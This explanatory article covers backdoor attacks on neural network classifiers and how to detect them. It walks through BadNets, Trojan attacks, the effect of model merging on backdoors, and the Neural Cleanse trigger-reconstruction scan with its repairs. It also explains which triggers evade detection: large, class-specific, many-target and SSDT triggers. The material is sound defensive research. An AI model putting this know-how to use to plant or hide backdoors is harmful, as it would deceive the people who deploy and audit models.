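# Backdoor detection in neural networks: trigger reconstruction, activation scanning and merged models

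## Backdoors, detectors and model merging

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or other feature that an attacker chose in advance. The network gives the answers its owner expects unless the trigger is present, in which case it gives the attacker's answer. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, date the surge of research on such attacks to 2017 and note that the US Army Research Office was soliciting countermeasures by 2019. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analysed 183 papers on defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. No standard method has emerged. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, observe that each defence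 targets a specific class of attacks and usually works well only under its own assumptions about what the attacker and defender can do.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe the best-known example in *BadNets*. They planted a backdoor in a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs match the labels on a set of example images (here 8,612 photographs of US signs). The researchers added copies of training images with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on the sign, and labelled the stop signs among these copies as speed limits. They then trained the network on the original and altered images together. Training does not distinguish false labels from true ones, so the weights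 encoded both the ordinary task and the link between the yellow square and speed limits.

The backdoored network classified 89.3% of clean images (those without the trigger) correctly on average, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. It labelled stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits 90.3% of the time. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. One photograph is little evidence of how often the trick would work on a road, but it shows that the trigger need not be a digital edit.

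The 90.3% figure is an attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. Guo and colleagues compute it on images from every class except the target class, the label the attacker wants. Images already in the target class would count as successes even for a clean network. The traffic-sign backdoor is slightly unusual because it acts only on stop signs. Most attacks and defences concern a trigger that sends inputs of any class to the target class, and *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) includes that property in its definition of a backdoor. A detector designed around such a definition may do worse on a trigger that works on inputs from only one class.

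Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because the held-back test images don't contain the trigger, so the tests measure only the behaviour that the attacker took care to preserve. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel as the trigger, Gu and colleagues found that the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In the traffic-sign experiment, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more than the averages suggest, from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was a yellow square and to 76.3% when it was a picture of a bomb. Someone who could compare the network with an honestly trained version might have noticed the drop, but a user who outsourced the training or downloaded the model usually has no such version.

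Data poisoning meant to ruin a model's overall performance is easier to catch than backdoor poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that the first kind usually shows up in standard metrics such as accuracy, while backdoor poisoning affects only a small set of inputs.

Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, though the two are easily confused. To make an adversarial example, an attacker computes a small change to one image that makes an unmodified model misclassify it. Wang and colleagues point out that the same change is ineffective on other images. A backdoor trigger works on many images, and the attacker can choose almost any trigger because the model has been trained to respond to it. Defenses against adversarial examples therefore do not necessarily protect against backdoors.

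The universal adversarial patch lies between the two. It is a computed pattern that fools an untampered model on many inputs, and Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor. The attacker cannot choose the patch freely, because it depends on the model's weaknesses, and its success rate is usually much lower than a real trigger's. It still complicates trigger reconstruction, the search by optimisation for an input change that acts as a trigger, because the search can find a working pattern in a clean model too. A working pattern is therefore not enough to show that a model has a backdoor, so Neural Cleanse looks for one that is abnormally small.

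### Inside the network: activations and embeddings

Many detectors examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its final answer. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds fixed offsets and applies a simple non-linear function. The results are that layer's activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

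Gu and colleagues found a trace of the backdoor in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network (one of the layers that pick out visual features). Three groups of neurons there were active if and only if the trigger was in the image, and the other neurons hardly reacted to it. This is encouraging for a defender, but the researchers found the groups by comparing average activations on clean and triggered images, and a defender who does not know the trigger has no triggered images to compare.

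An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents an input so that similar meanings lie close together. CLIP, a widely used family of image models, classifies images by comparing embeddings. One part of the model turns a photograph into a vector, and another turns short descriptions such as "stop sign" and "speed limit" into vectors of the same length. The model predicts the class whose description has the vector most similar to the photograph's. A backdoor in such a model has to move the embedding of an image containing the trigger towards the embedding of the target class's description.

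### What each kind of detector needs

Guo and colleagues sort defences by whether they act on the training dataset, the finished model, or the data that users feed to it. The corresponding detectors are training-data scans, model scans and input monitors. Each needs different materials, and a defender's choice often depends mainly on which are available.

| Detector | Weights | Clean samples | Training data | Live inputs |
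|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data scan: looks for poisoned examples | Often, from a model trained on the data | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Model scan: checks a finished model before use | Usually | Usually | No | No |
| Input monitor: flags suspicious inputs during use | Sometimes | Often | No | Yes |

A training-data scan checks the examples individually or the dataset as a whole, so that the defender can remove the poisoned examples and retrain. Some scans need a trained model to analyze the data. Activation Clustering, for example, groups the examples by the activations they produce in the model.

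Model scans do not need the training data. Wang and colleagues assume only that the defender has the trained network, a set of correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to test it. The scan produces a result before anyone relies on the model, and that result may include the target class and an approximate trigger.

An input monitor checks inputs while the model is in use, so it can detect an attack only once the attacker submits an input containing the trigger. *TED++* (2025) likens this kind of detection to a firewall and recommends it for models obtained from third parties. STRIP, an early example, perturbs each input and checks how stable the prediction remains. Speed matters more for input monitors than for other detectors because every prediction requires a check, and a monitor that takes a second per image is too slow for use in a car.

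All of these detectors can miss poisoned items or flag clean ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Guo and colleagues therefore use both the true positive rate, which is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the true negative rate, which is the share of clean items that it lets through. A detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero.

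The attacker's role also limits the choice of detector. If the attacker only added bad examples to a public dataset, whoever trains the model can inspect the data and use any kind of detector. If the attacker trained the model, the defender receives the finished weights and cannot scan the training data. Abad and colleagues report that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed apply after training, a category that includes methods for removing backdoors as well as finding them. They say defences in the field typically assume access to a trusted set of clean samples. They also report that over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain small, simple images, while only about 20% of the papers used the harder ImageNet-1K. Good detection rates in this literature may therefore not carry over to harder images.

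### Merging models

The suspect models discussed so far each had a single training history, but many models now have several. A common way to build a specialised model is to fine-tune a large pre-trained one, which means training it further on a narrower task. Model merging combines the weights of several such fine-tuned models, called source models, into one model without further training. The source models must share an architecture, and the usual algorithms also require that they started from the same pre-trained weights.

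The basic quantity is the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define as the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained weights. It records what fine-tuning changed. The person who merges multiplies each task vector by a number, the merging coefficient, and adds the results to the pre-trained model:

merged weights = pre-trained weights + the sum of (merging coefficient × task vector)

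Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the pre-trained model, 1.4 in one source model and 0.8 in another. Its entries in the two task vectors are +0.4 and −0.2. With a coefficient of 0.3 for both, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 1.06. Merging keeps only 30% of each source model's change, and here the two changes partly cancel because they have opposite signs. The same calculation applies to every weight in the model.

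Merging algorithms differ mainly in how they set the coefficients and how they modify the task vectors beforehand. Simple averaging takes the mean of the source models' weights, which is equivalent to setting each coefficient to one divided by the number of models. In the example, averaging gives 1.1. *Model soups* (2022) showed that averaging several fine-tuned models can often produce a model better than the best of them, without adding computation at inference.

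Ilharco and colleagues' task arithmetic adds up the task vectors and scales them all by one coefficient, which they tuned on held-out data. Other papers fix the coefficient in advance. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.3 regardless of how many models are merged.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) presents TIES, a method that handles source models whose changes to a weight go in opposite directions. TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector (the top 20% in the standard recipe). For each weight, it then compares the total upward change with the total downward change and averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. If both changes in the example survive the trimming, the upward total is larger (0.4 against 0.2), so the −0.2 is dropped. With the recipe's coefficient of 1, the merged weight is 1.4, the same as in one of the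 source models. The choice of algorithm can therefore determine whether a change, including one that carries a backdoor, is diluted, kept whole or removed.

Some newer algorithms compute the coefficients from data. RegMean sets them so that each layer of the merged model produces activations close to those of the source models. AdaMerging uses a separate coefficient for each task vector in each layer and tunes them on unlabelled examples.

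Merged models lose some accuracy, though often less than one might expect. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from eight image-classification tasks and kept, on average, 98.9% of the separate fine-tuned models' accuracy. When they combined all eight tasks in one model, the best result kept 91.2%. Yadav and colleagues tested merging methods on a large image model with no validation data for tuning. Simple averaging reached 79.6% accuracy, task arithmetic 83.3% and TIES 86.0%, compared with 94.2% for the separate models. Such losses can be acceptable to someone who would otherwise have to store and run a model for each task.

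### The position of the person who merges

Merging needs no training data, which makes it convenient but also lets people merge models whose training data they have never seen. When Ilharco and colleagues wanted extra task vectors for a language model, they searched Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models, and tried all 427 compatible candidates they found. Zhang and colleagues describe this use of public models as common practice, and also consider companies that pool models each has trained on private data. In both settings, the person merging has other people's models but not their training data, so a defender can't scan that data for any of the source models.

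Earlier evidence gives some reason to worry that backdoors survive changes to the weights. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean images of Swedish signs. On clean Swedish signs, the new network was 74.9% accurate, against 72.7% for one derived from a US network without a backdoor. With the trigger present, the figures were 61.6% and 70.2%. But the retraining did not change the convolutional layers, which contained the neurons that responded to the trigger. Merging alters weights throughout the image-processing part of a model and scales down each source model's contribution. Zhang and colleagues report that the success rate of existing backdoor attacks falls below 20% after merging, although they also designed one that stays above that rate.

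A defender who merges models can scan the source models beforehand or the merged model afterwards. Scanning the source models examines any backdoor at full strength, but it requires one scan per model and clean samples for every task, which a partner with private data may not supply. The merged model needs only one scan, but by then merging has rescaled and mixed the source models' weights, including any backdoor.

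## Neural Cleanse on six infected image classifiers

Neural Cleanse is the best-known model scan for image classifiers. When Wang and colleagues published it in 2019, they knew of only two tested defences against backdoors. Both assumed that the defender already knew the model was infected (their term for containing a backdoor). Neural Cleanse is meant to determine first whether there is a backdoor, then identify the target class and reconstruct the trigger. It is still a standard point of comparison. For example, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured their own detector against it in *CLIP-Inspector*.

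### A short path to the target class

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Moving a picture of a stop sign into the speed-limit region of an uninfected network normally requires changing much of the picture. A single change that moves every image into that region usually has to be larger still, because it must override the features of all the other classes.

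A backdoor adds a shortcut. Adding the trigger is already a change that sends every input to the target class, so the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues express the idea as a chain of inequalities (≪ means "much smaller than"):

smallest change that sends all inputs to the target class ≤ size of the trigger ≪ smallest change that sends all inputs to any other class

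The first inequality follows from the definition of a backdoor, as long as the trigger works on every input. The second holds if the attacker chose a small trigger to avoid notice and if clean labels require large changes. Nothing guarantees either condition, so experiments are needed to show that the gap is wide enough to measure.

To scan a model, the defender picks one label and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to images of all other labels. The defender repeats the search for every label, so a model with 43 labels yields 43 candidate triggers. An outlier test then flags any candidate that is abnormally small compared with the others.

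Wang and colleagues first considered simpler signs of a backdoor. Looking for triggers in the inputs is hard because a trigger can have any shape, and they judged the activations of internal layers too poorly understood to support a general rule. They also checked whether the model's mistakes on clean images lean towards one label, since the model might assign the backdoor's target label to some of those images too. This check consistently failed on their infected traffic-sign model.

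### Searching for the smallest trigger

A search by optimisation needs a description of the trigger that a computer can adjust in small steps. Neural Cleanse uses two arrays of numbers. The pattern, written Δ, has the same height, width and colour channels as the input image and holds the trigger's colours. The mask, written m, has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and this number sets how strongly the pattern covers the image there. For each pixel and colour channel,

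altered pixel = (1 − m) × original pixel + m × Δ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between blend the two. For example, if a pixel has brightness 100, the pattern has brightness 250 at that position and the mask is 0.2, the altered pixel has brightness 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. Earlier attacks used only masks of 0 and 1, since a sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't. Neural Cleanse allows intermediate values so that its search can change the mask gradually.

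For a label y, the search looks for the mask and pattern that make the following sum as small as possible over a set of clean images x:

ℓ(y, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|

Here A(x, m, Δ) is the clean image with the candidate trigger applied, and f is the network's prediction for it. The first term, ℓ, is the classification loss. Wang and colleagues use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. A low loss across the clean images therefore means the candidate works as a trigger for y.

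The second term penalises size, measured by |m|, the L1 norm of the mask, which here is the sum of its entries. A solid square of 4 × 4 pixels has size 16, and so does a faint pattern that covers 32 pixels at half strength. Colour does not affect size, so at a given mask value, changing a pixel from white to black adds the same penalty as changing it from white to pale grey.

The weight λ determines how much a trigger's size counts relative to its loss. Suppose one candidate trigger has a loss of 0.02 and a size of 80, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a size of 20. With λ = 0.0001, the totals are 0.028 and 0.102, so the search selects the larger, slightly more reliable trigger. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.82 and 0.30, so it selects the smaller one. λ needs to be high enough to remove unnecessary pixels but low enough that the trigger still works.

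For this reason, Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the candidate keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to the label. They report that detection was not sensitive to the exact threshold. *BEAGLE* (2023), a later paper on backdoor forensics, describes the weight as increasing gradually, which shrinks the trigger while the loss term keeps it effective. Because every label is held to the same success rate, in clean and infected models alike, only a trigger's size can point to a backdoor. Otherwise, one label might get a small trigger merely because that trigger worked on only half the images.

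The search uses Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm. At each step, it calculates from the network's weights how a small change to each entry of the mask and pattern would affect the sum, then adjusts the entries to lower it. The weights stay unchanged. The main experiments used the models' training images as the clean images, which is more than many defenders have, so the researchers repeated the scans with only half of the test images. The results again separated every infected model from every clean one.

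### The outlier test

The search gives the defender one number per label, the size of its reconstructed trigger. Neural Cleanse then decides whether any of these numbers is too small. The table illustrates this with an invented ten-label model, listing the sizes in order and the distance of each from the median.

| Trigger size | 12 | 60 | 62 | 65 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 78 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
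| Distance from median | 57 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

The median size is 69, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The next step is to take the median of the distances. In order, they are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 9, 11 and 57, so their median is 6.5. This number is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the sizes usually spread. The anomaly index of a label is then

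anomaly index = distance from the median ÷ (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The label with a trigger size of 12 has an index of 57 ÷ (1.4826 × 6.5), or about 5.9. This is above the threshold of 2, so the test flags the label as the target class of a backdoor. The label at 80 has an index of about 1.1. A label at 100 would have an index of 3.2 but would not be flagged, because Neural Cleanse ignores outliers at the large end. An unusually large trigger only means that inputs must be changed a lot before the model assigns them that label.

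The constant 1.4826 converts the median absolute deviation into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within about 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, and 1.4826 is one divided by 0.6745. An index of 2 therefore corresponds to two standard deviations from the median. The test uses medians because a single extreme value barely changes them, whereas the backdoored label would distort the mean and standard deviation. In the example, the value of 12 lowers the mean to 64.2 and raises the standard deviation to about 19, so the label would score less than 3 if the test used those measures.

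Wang and colleagues say that a label with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. That figure assumes a normal distribution, in which about 5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the centre, half of them on the low side. But trigger sizes cannot be negative, and the researchers acknowledge that their distribution is not symmetric. The threshold of 2 is therefore better treated as a convention that worked in their experiments than as a sign that the model is 95% likely to be infected.

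If the backdoored label's trigger had size 55 instead of 12, the median would stay at 69 and the median absolute deviation at 6.5, but the label's distance from the median would fall to 14. Its index would be 14 ÷ 9.6, or about 1.5, which is too low for the test to flag, even though the label would still have the smallest trigger in the model. In this example, the test misses any trigger larger than about 50.

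A model's anomaly index is that of its smallest trigger. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) state this rule in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* and point out that it cannot work for a model with only two labels. The two trigger sizes are equally far from their median, so that distance equals the median absolute deviation and the index is always 1 ÷ 1.4826, or about 0.67, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

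### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six infected models, four of which they made with the BadNets method of Gu and colleagues. Of these four, one reads handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), one classifies German traffic signs (GTSRB), and two recognise faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). PubFig has only 5,850 training images, so they built its model by fine-tuning the last four layers of a larger face-recognition network. For each of the four, they picked a target class at random and used a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The altered images made up 10% to 20% of the training data, a share that Guo and colleagues call the poisoning ratio.

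The other two models were infected with a different method, the Trojan Attack, whose inventors shared them. That attack does not need the original training data. It uses a trigger that strongly activates particular neurons in the trained network, then retrains the network to connect those neurons to the target class. Both models recognise 2,622 faces. Trojan Square's trigger is a square in the corner, and Trojan Watermark's is text with a symbol. Each trigger covers 7% of the image, compared with roughly 1% to 2% for the BadNets squares.

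| Model | Labels | Trigger | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images, infected model | Accuracy, clean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 4 × 4 square | 99.9% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 4 × 4 square | 97.4% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 5 × 5 square | 97.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 × 24 square | 97.0% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | Square, 7% of image | 99.9% | 70.8% | 77.2% |
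| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | Text and symbol, 7% of image | 97.6% | 71.4% | 77.2% |

All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean versions were below 2. In each infected model, the target class also had by far the smallest reconstructed trigger. The method relies on this difference in size, which appeared in both kinds of attack and in networks with 10 to 2,622 labels. The two Trojan models share one clean original, so only five clean networks were tested. None raised a false alarm, but the sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare.

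The test was less precise about individual labels. In four of the models, it flagged only the target label. In Trojan Square it also flagged one clean label, and in YouTube Face it also flagged 23 clean labels, although sorting the flagged labels by trigger size still put the target label first.

Chance may explain some of these false flags. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean labels would fall below the threshold without any backdoor, and 2.3% of 1,283 is 29. But the clean version of the YouTube Face model should then have had a similar number of flagged labels, and it had none. Wang and colleagues instead say that the flagged labels are more vulnerable than the rest, meaning that a smaller change can make the model assign other faces to them, and that this is a useful warning in itself. They also found that repairing the falsely flagged labels along with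 the real one reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The extra flags therefore matter little to a defender who intends to repair the model anyway. They would matter more to someone deciding whether to accuse a supplier, or trying to find out whom the attacker meant to impersonate.

### Reconstructed and original triggers

The researchers knew the attackers' triggers, so they could compare them with the reconstructed ones. The reconstructed triggers had slightly higher success rates, as expected, because the search optimises for success. All of them worked on more than 97.5% of images, compared with more than 97.0% for the originals. Their size and effect inside the network are more informative. The last column of the table compares the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that are most important to each trigger. It gives the number of neurons the two sets share divided by the number in either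 set, so identical sets score 1.

| Model | Size of original trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger | Reconstructed as share of original | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 75% | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 92% | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 91% | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171 | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 16% | 0.12 |

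In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the white square and looked roughly like it, with some pixels missing and some in other colours. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. A network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colours, in which case a slightly different pattern activates the backdoor more effectively than the attacker's. The size penalty also removes every pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. The PubFig square had many such pixels, since a pattern of size 171 could replace the original of size 576.

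The mismatch is much larger in the Trojan models. The reconstructed triggers appeared in other parts of the image, looked nothing like the originals, and were about eleven times smaller for Trojan Square and six times smaller for Trojan Watermark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack strengthening the connection from a few chosen neurons to the target class. This also affects other neurons, so many patterns besides the attacker's can activate the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest of them.

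A reconstructed trigger is a solution to an optimisation problem, so it need not resemble the attacker's trigger. The mismatch does not harm detection and can even help it. The Trojan triggers were the largest of the six, and if the search had returned them at full size, the target classes would have looked much less unusual. But a defender who hopes to learn what to look for in the physical world, such as a certain sticker or watermark, could be misled. The defender cannot tell from the reconstruction alone whether it resembles the original trigger, because the original is not available for comparison.

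In every model, images with the reconstructed trigger activated the most important neurons 3 to 7 times as strongly as clean images did. By that measure, the reconstructed trigger activates the backdoor. In Trojan Square, though, the average activation was 8.1 with the reconstructed trigger and 17.1 with the original, compared with 2.1 for clean images, and the most important neurons for the two triggers were largely different. Repairs that use the reconstructed trigger in place of the original depend on the two triggers producing similar activations.

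### Computing time

Scan time depends largely on the number of labels, because every label needs its own search. On the YouTube Face model, a search took 14.6 seconds on average, and the full scan of 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card. The Trojan models have twice as many labels and a larger network, and a full scan of such models can take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues save time by stopping most of the searches early. The optimisation finds an approximate trigger within the first few iterations and then refines it, so the ranking of labels by trigger size settles long before the sizes do. For the YouTube Face model, they listed the 100 labels with the smallest triggers after each iteration and stopped once consecutive lists had shared more than 50 labels for ten iterations in a row. They then completed the search for the 100 labels on the final list and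 for another 100 chosen at random. The random labels are needed because the outlier test depends on the usual spread of sizes, which can't be estimated from the smallest triggers alone.

The first phase took 35 minutes and the second 44, a total of 1.3 hours, or a quarter of the full scan's time. The shorter scan still flagged the right label, with an anomaly index of 3.92 compared with 3.91 for the full scan, and it wrongly flagged nine clean labels instead of 23. The researchers had already used it for the main results on the Trojan models. A target class whose trigger shrinks late in the search could drop out before the second phase. This did not happen in YouTube Face, where the target class reached a stable rank after about 12 iterations, but that result covers only one backdoor in one model.

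### Three repairs

Once the scan identifies a target class, the defender can reject the model. Wang and colleagues note that this is not always practical, for instance when the task is unusual and no other supplier offers a suitable model. They therefore tested three ways to keep using an infected model, all using the reconstructed trigger.

The quickest defense is an input filter built from the results of the scan. The defender finds the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the reconstructed trigger, and rejects any input for which their average activation exceeds a threshold. The defender uses clean images to set the threshold. When the researchers allowed the filter to reject 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in each of the BadNets models. It missed 4.3% in one Trojan model and 28.5% in the other, where the attacker's trigger activates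 mostly different neurons from the reconstructed one.

Neuron pruning changes the model itself. The defender ranks neurons by how much more active they are with the reconstructed trigger than without it, then sets the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero until the trigger stops working. In the traffic-sign model, pruning about 30% of the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero and accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but removing only those did not disable it because lower-ranked neurons could still activate it. In YouTube Face, where the layer has only 160 neurons and many serve both normal classification and the backdoor, accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead worked far better, reducing the attack success rate to below 1% and accuracy by less than 0.8%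 in all four BadNets models.

Pruning failed on the Trojan models, and a defender could not have noticed, because a defender has only the reconstructed trigger to test with. In Trojan Square, removing 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, which would have suggested that the repair had largely succeeded, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

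Unlearning was the most effective of the three methods. The defender applies the reconstructed trigger to some clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model a little further, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original clean training data (all of it for PubFig), added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of these images and trained for a single pass. The success rate of the attacker's original trigger fell to 6.7% or less in all six models, including 3.7% in Trojan Square and zero in Trojan Watermark. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, in the traffic-sign model. Accuracy in the two Trojan models rose from about 71% to 79%, because the further training repaired some of the damage the attack had done.

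To find out how much of this was due to the trigger, the researchers also retrained the models on clean images alone. In the BadNets models, the original trigger still succeeded more than 93% of the time, so the reconstructed trigger was essential. In the Trojan models, clean images alone reduced the success rate to 10.9% and zero. The reconstructed triggers were therefore least accurate in the models where repair depended on them least. Clean images worked there because the Trojan Attack is fragile, and they might not work against another attack whose trigger is reconstructed equally poorly.

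Unlearning takes more computation than pruning but, according to Wang and colleagues, one to two orders of magnitude less than training a model from scratch. It also requires labelled images, which came from the original dataset in these tests. A defender who downloaded the model would have to use other clean samples for the same task.

### What the method assumes

Wang and colleagues limit their claims to backdoors that meet three conditions. They also tested backdoors that violate each one, with mixed results.

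Neural Cleanse needs the trigger to be small. It can recognise a target class only if that class's trigger is well below the usual size for clean labels, as the example in which a trigger of size 55 passed shows. The limit therefore depends on the model as well as the attacker. "Small" here means that the mask has a low sum, so a barely visible change that spreads over the whole image can count as large. Jindal and colleagues tested an adapted Neural Cleanse on CLIP models with several kinds of trigger, including faint ones of this sort. It separated infected from clean models no better than guessing, with a score of 0.495, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

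The test works only if most labels are clean, because it compares each label's trigger size with the median. In the ten-label example, four target classes with triggers of size 12 would still have an index of about 3.8 each. With five, the median falls to 41, halfway between the two groups, and the index drops to 0.67. Wang and colleagues think an attacker who wants to remain undetected is unlikely to put so many backdoors into one model.

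Neural Cleanse also relies on the trigger working on images of every class. For each label, it searches for one change that makes the model assign more than 99% of all clean images to that label. If the attacker's trigger affects only one class, as the yellow square did with stop signs in the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, it falls far short of that rate. The search then enlarges the trigger until it works on the other classes too, and the result may be no smaller than the trigger for a clean label. Searching separately for every pair of source and target classes would avoid this problem, but it would multiply the number of searches by roughly the number of labels. For the YouTube Face model, at 14.6 seconds a search, that would take most of a year.

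## Triggers that Neural Cleanse misses, and later reconstruction methods

Wang and colleagues tried the pairwise search on a small MNIST digit classifier with a backdoor that affected only one source class. They reconstructed a trigger for every pair of source and target classes, using only images of the source class, and the outlier test on the trigger sizes found the backdoor. The search was feasible because ten labels make only 90 pairs. For larger models, they suggest a divide-and-conquer search, which would take only about log N times as much computation as the standard scan for a model with N labels, but they left its evaluation to future work.

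Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, later ran the standard version of Neural Cleanse on 20 models infected with SSDT, an attack whose trigger works only on chosen source classes and differs from one image to the next. Neural Cleanse flagged none of them. The method relies on the trigger working on every class and on there being a single pattern for the search to find, and neither is true of SSDT.

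### Large triggers, many targets, many triggers

Wang and colleagues also tested larger triggers, enlarging the white square in the traffic-sign model from 4 × 4 pixels to 16 × 16, a quarter of the image. The reconstructed trigger grew with the square. Once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, the target class's trigger was no longer unusually small, and the anomaly index fell below the threshold of 2.

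| Model | Labels | Largest trigger detected, share of image | Most target classes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 18% | 3 (30%) |
| GTSRB | 43 | about 19% | 8 (19%) |
| PubFig | 65 | not reported | 24 (37%) |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 39% | 375 (29%) |

The size limit depends on how much of an image must change before the model assigns it a clean label. Wang and colleagues say this amount rises with the number of labels, which would explain why the scan still worked with much larger triggers on the face model than on the digit reader.

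The last column covers models with several backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class. The measured limits are well below half of the labels, probably because trigger sizes for clean labels vary more in real models than in the simplified ten-label example earlier. For YouTube Face, the limit hardly helps an attacker, because the average attack success rate was already dropping once more than 15.6% of the labels were targets.

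In these models, reconstruction still produced the correct trigger for every target class. These triggers were smaller than any clean label's and looked like the originals. A cautious defender could therefore inspect the triggers by eye, or repair every label without waiting for the test to flag one. With all 43 traffic-sign labels infected, unlearning all the reconstructed triggers reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. The test failed because it compares labels with each other, so a method that judges each label on its own would not have this problem.

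When several triggers share one target class, a single repair may not remove them all. The researchers gave the traffic-sign model nine white squares with the same target class, placed in the corners, at the edges and in the centre, each with a success rate above 90%. One round of scanning and unlearning found and removed only one of them, so a defender who stopped after this apparently successful repair would leave eight working triggers in the model. Three rounds brought the success rates of all nine below 5%.

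When Wang and colleagues replaced the white square trigger with a square of randomly coloured pixels, Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in all four BadNets models.

### False triggers

The scan also assumes that the search finds something close to the smallest trigger, and that clean labels have no small triggers of their own. These assumptions can fail. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on a model trained on CIFAR-10, and the search returned a working trigger that no attacker had planted. The search worked as designed, but the pattern it found was a crude picture of an aeroplane, and adding it to other pictures made the model classify them as aeroplanes.

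These patterns are examples of the universal adversarial patches described earlier. They also interfere with the search for real triggers, because both satisfy the same objective. The optimisation moves in small steps and can stop at a local minimum, where no small adjustment improves the candidate even though a much smaller trigger exists. If that happens for the target class, its trigger size looks ordinary and the scan misses the backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum note that this can happen even with the simple patches that Neural Cleanse was designed to find.

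Their remedy, calibrated trigger inversion, uses a second model for comparison. The defender first makes a copy of the suspect model and repairs it as a precaution. The repair fine-tunes the copy on a small set of clean samples, keeping its weights close to the original's while pushing its internal representations of images away from the original's. Clean images keep the ordinary task intact during this process, but nothing in them preserves the link between the trigger and the target class. For each label, the defender then searches for a trigger that minimises

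loss(suspect model's answer, candidate label) + loss(repaired model's answer, true label)

The first term is the familiar one, which favours triggers that fool the suspect model. The second penalises any trigger that also fools the repaired copy. An aeroplane-like pattern fools both models, because they are nearly identical on ordinary images, so the second term steers the search away from it. A planted trigger satisfies both terms because it works on the suspect model and leaves the repaired one largely unaffected.

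The trigger's size no longer matters. Lukas and Kerschbaum base the anomaly score on how differently the two models respond to the reconstructed trigger, and take the highest score over all labels as the score of the model. (Their printed pseudocode subtracts the repaired model's accuracy from the trigger's success rate. Read literally, that would give a genuine backdoor a low score, so the formula probably contains a slip.)

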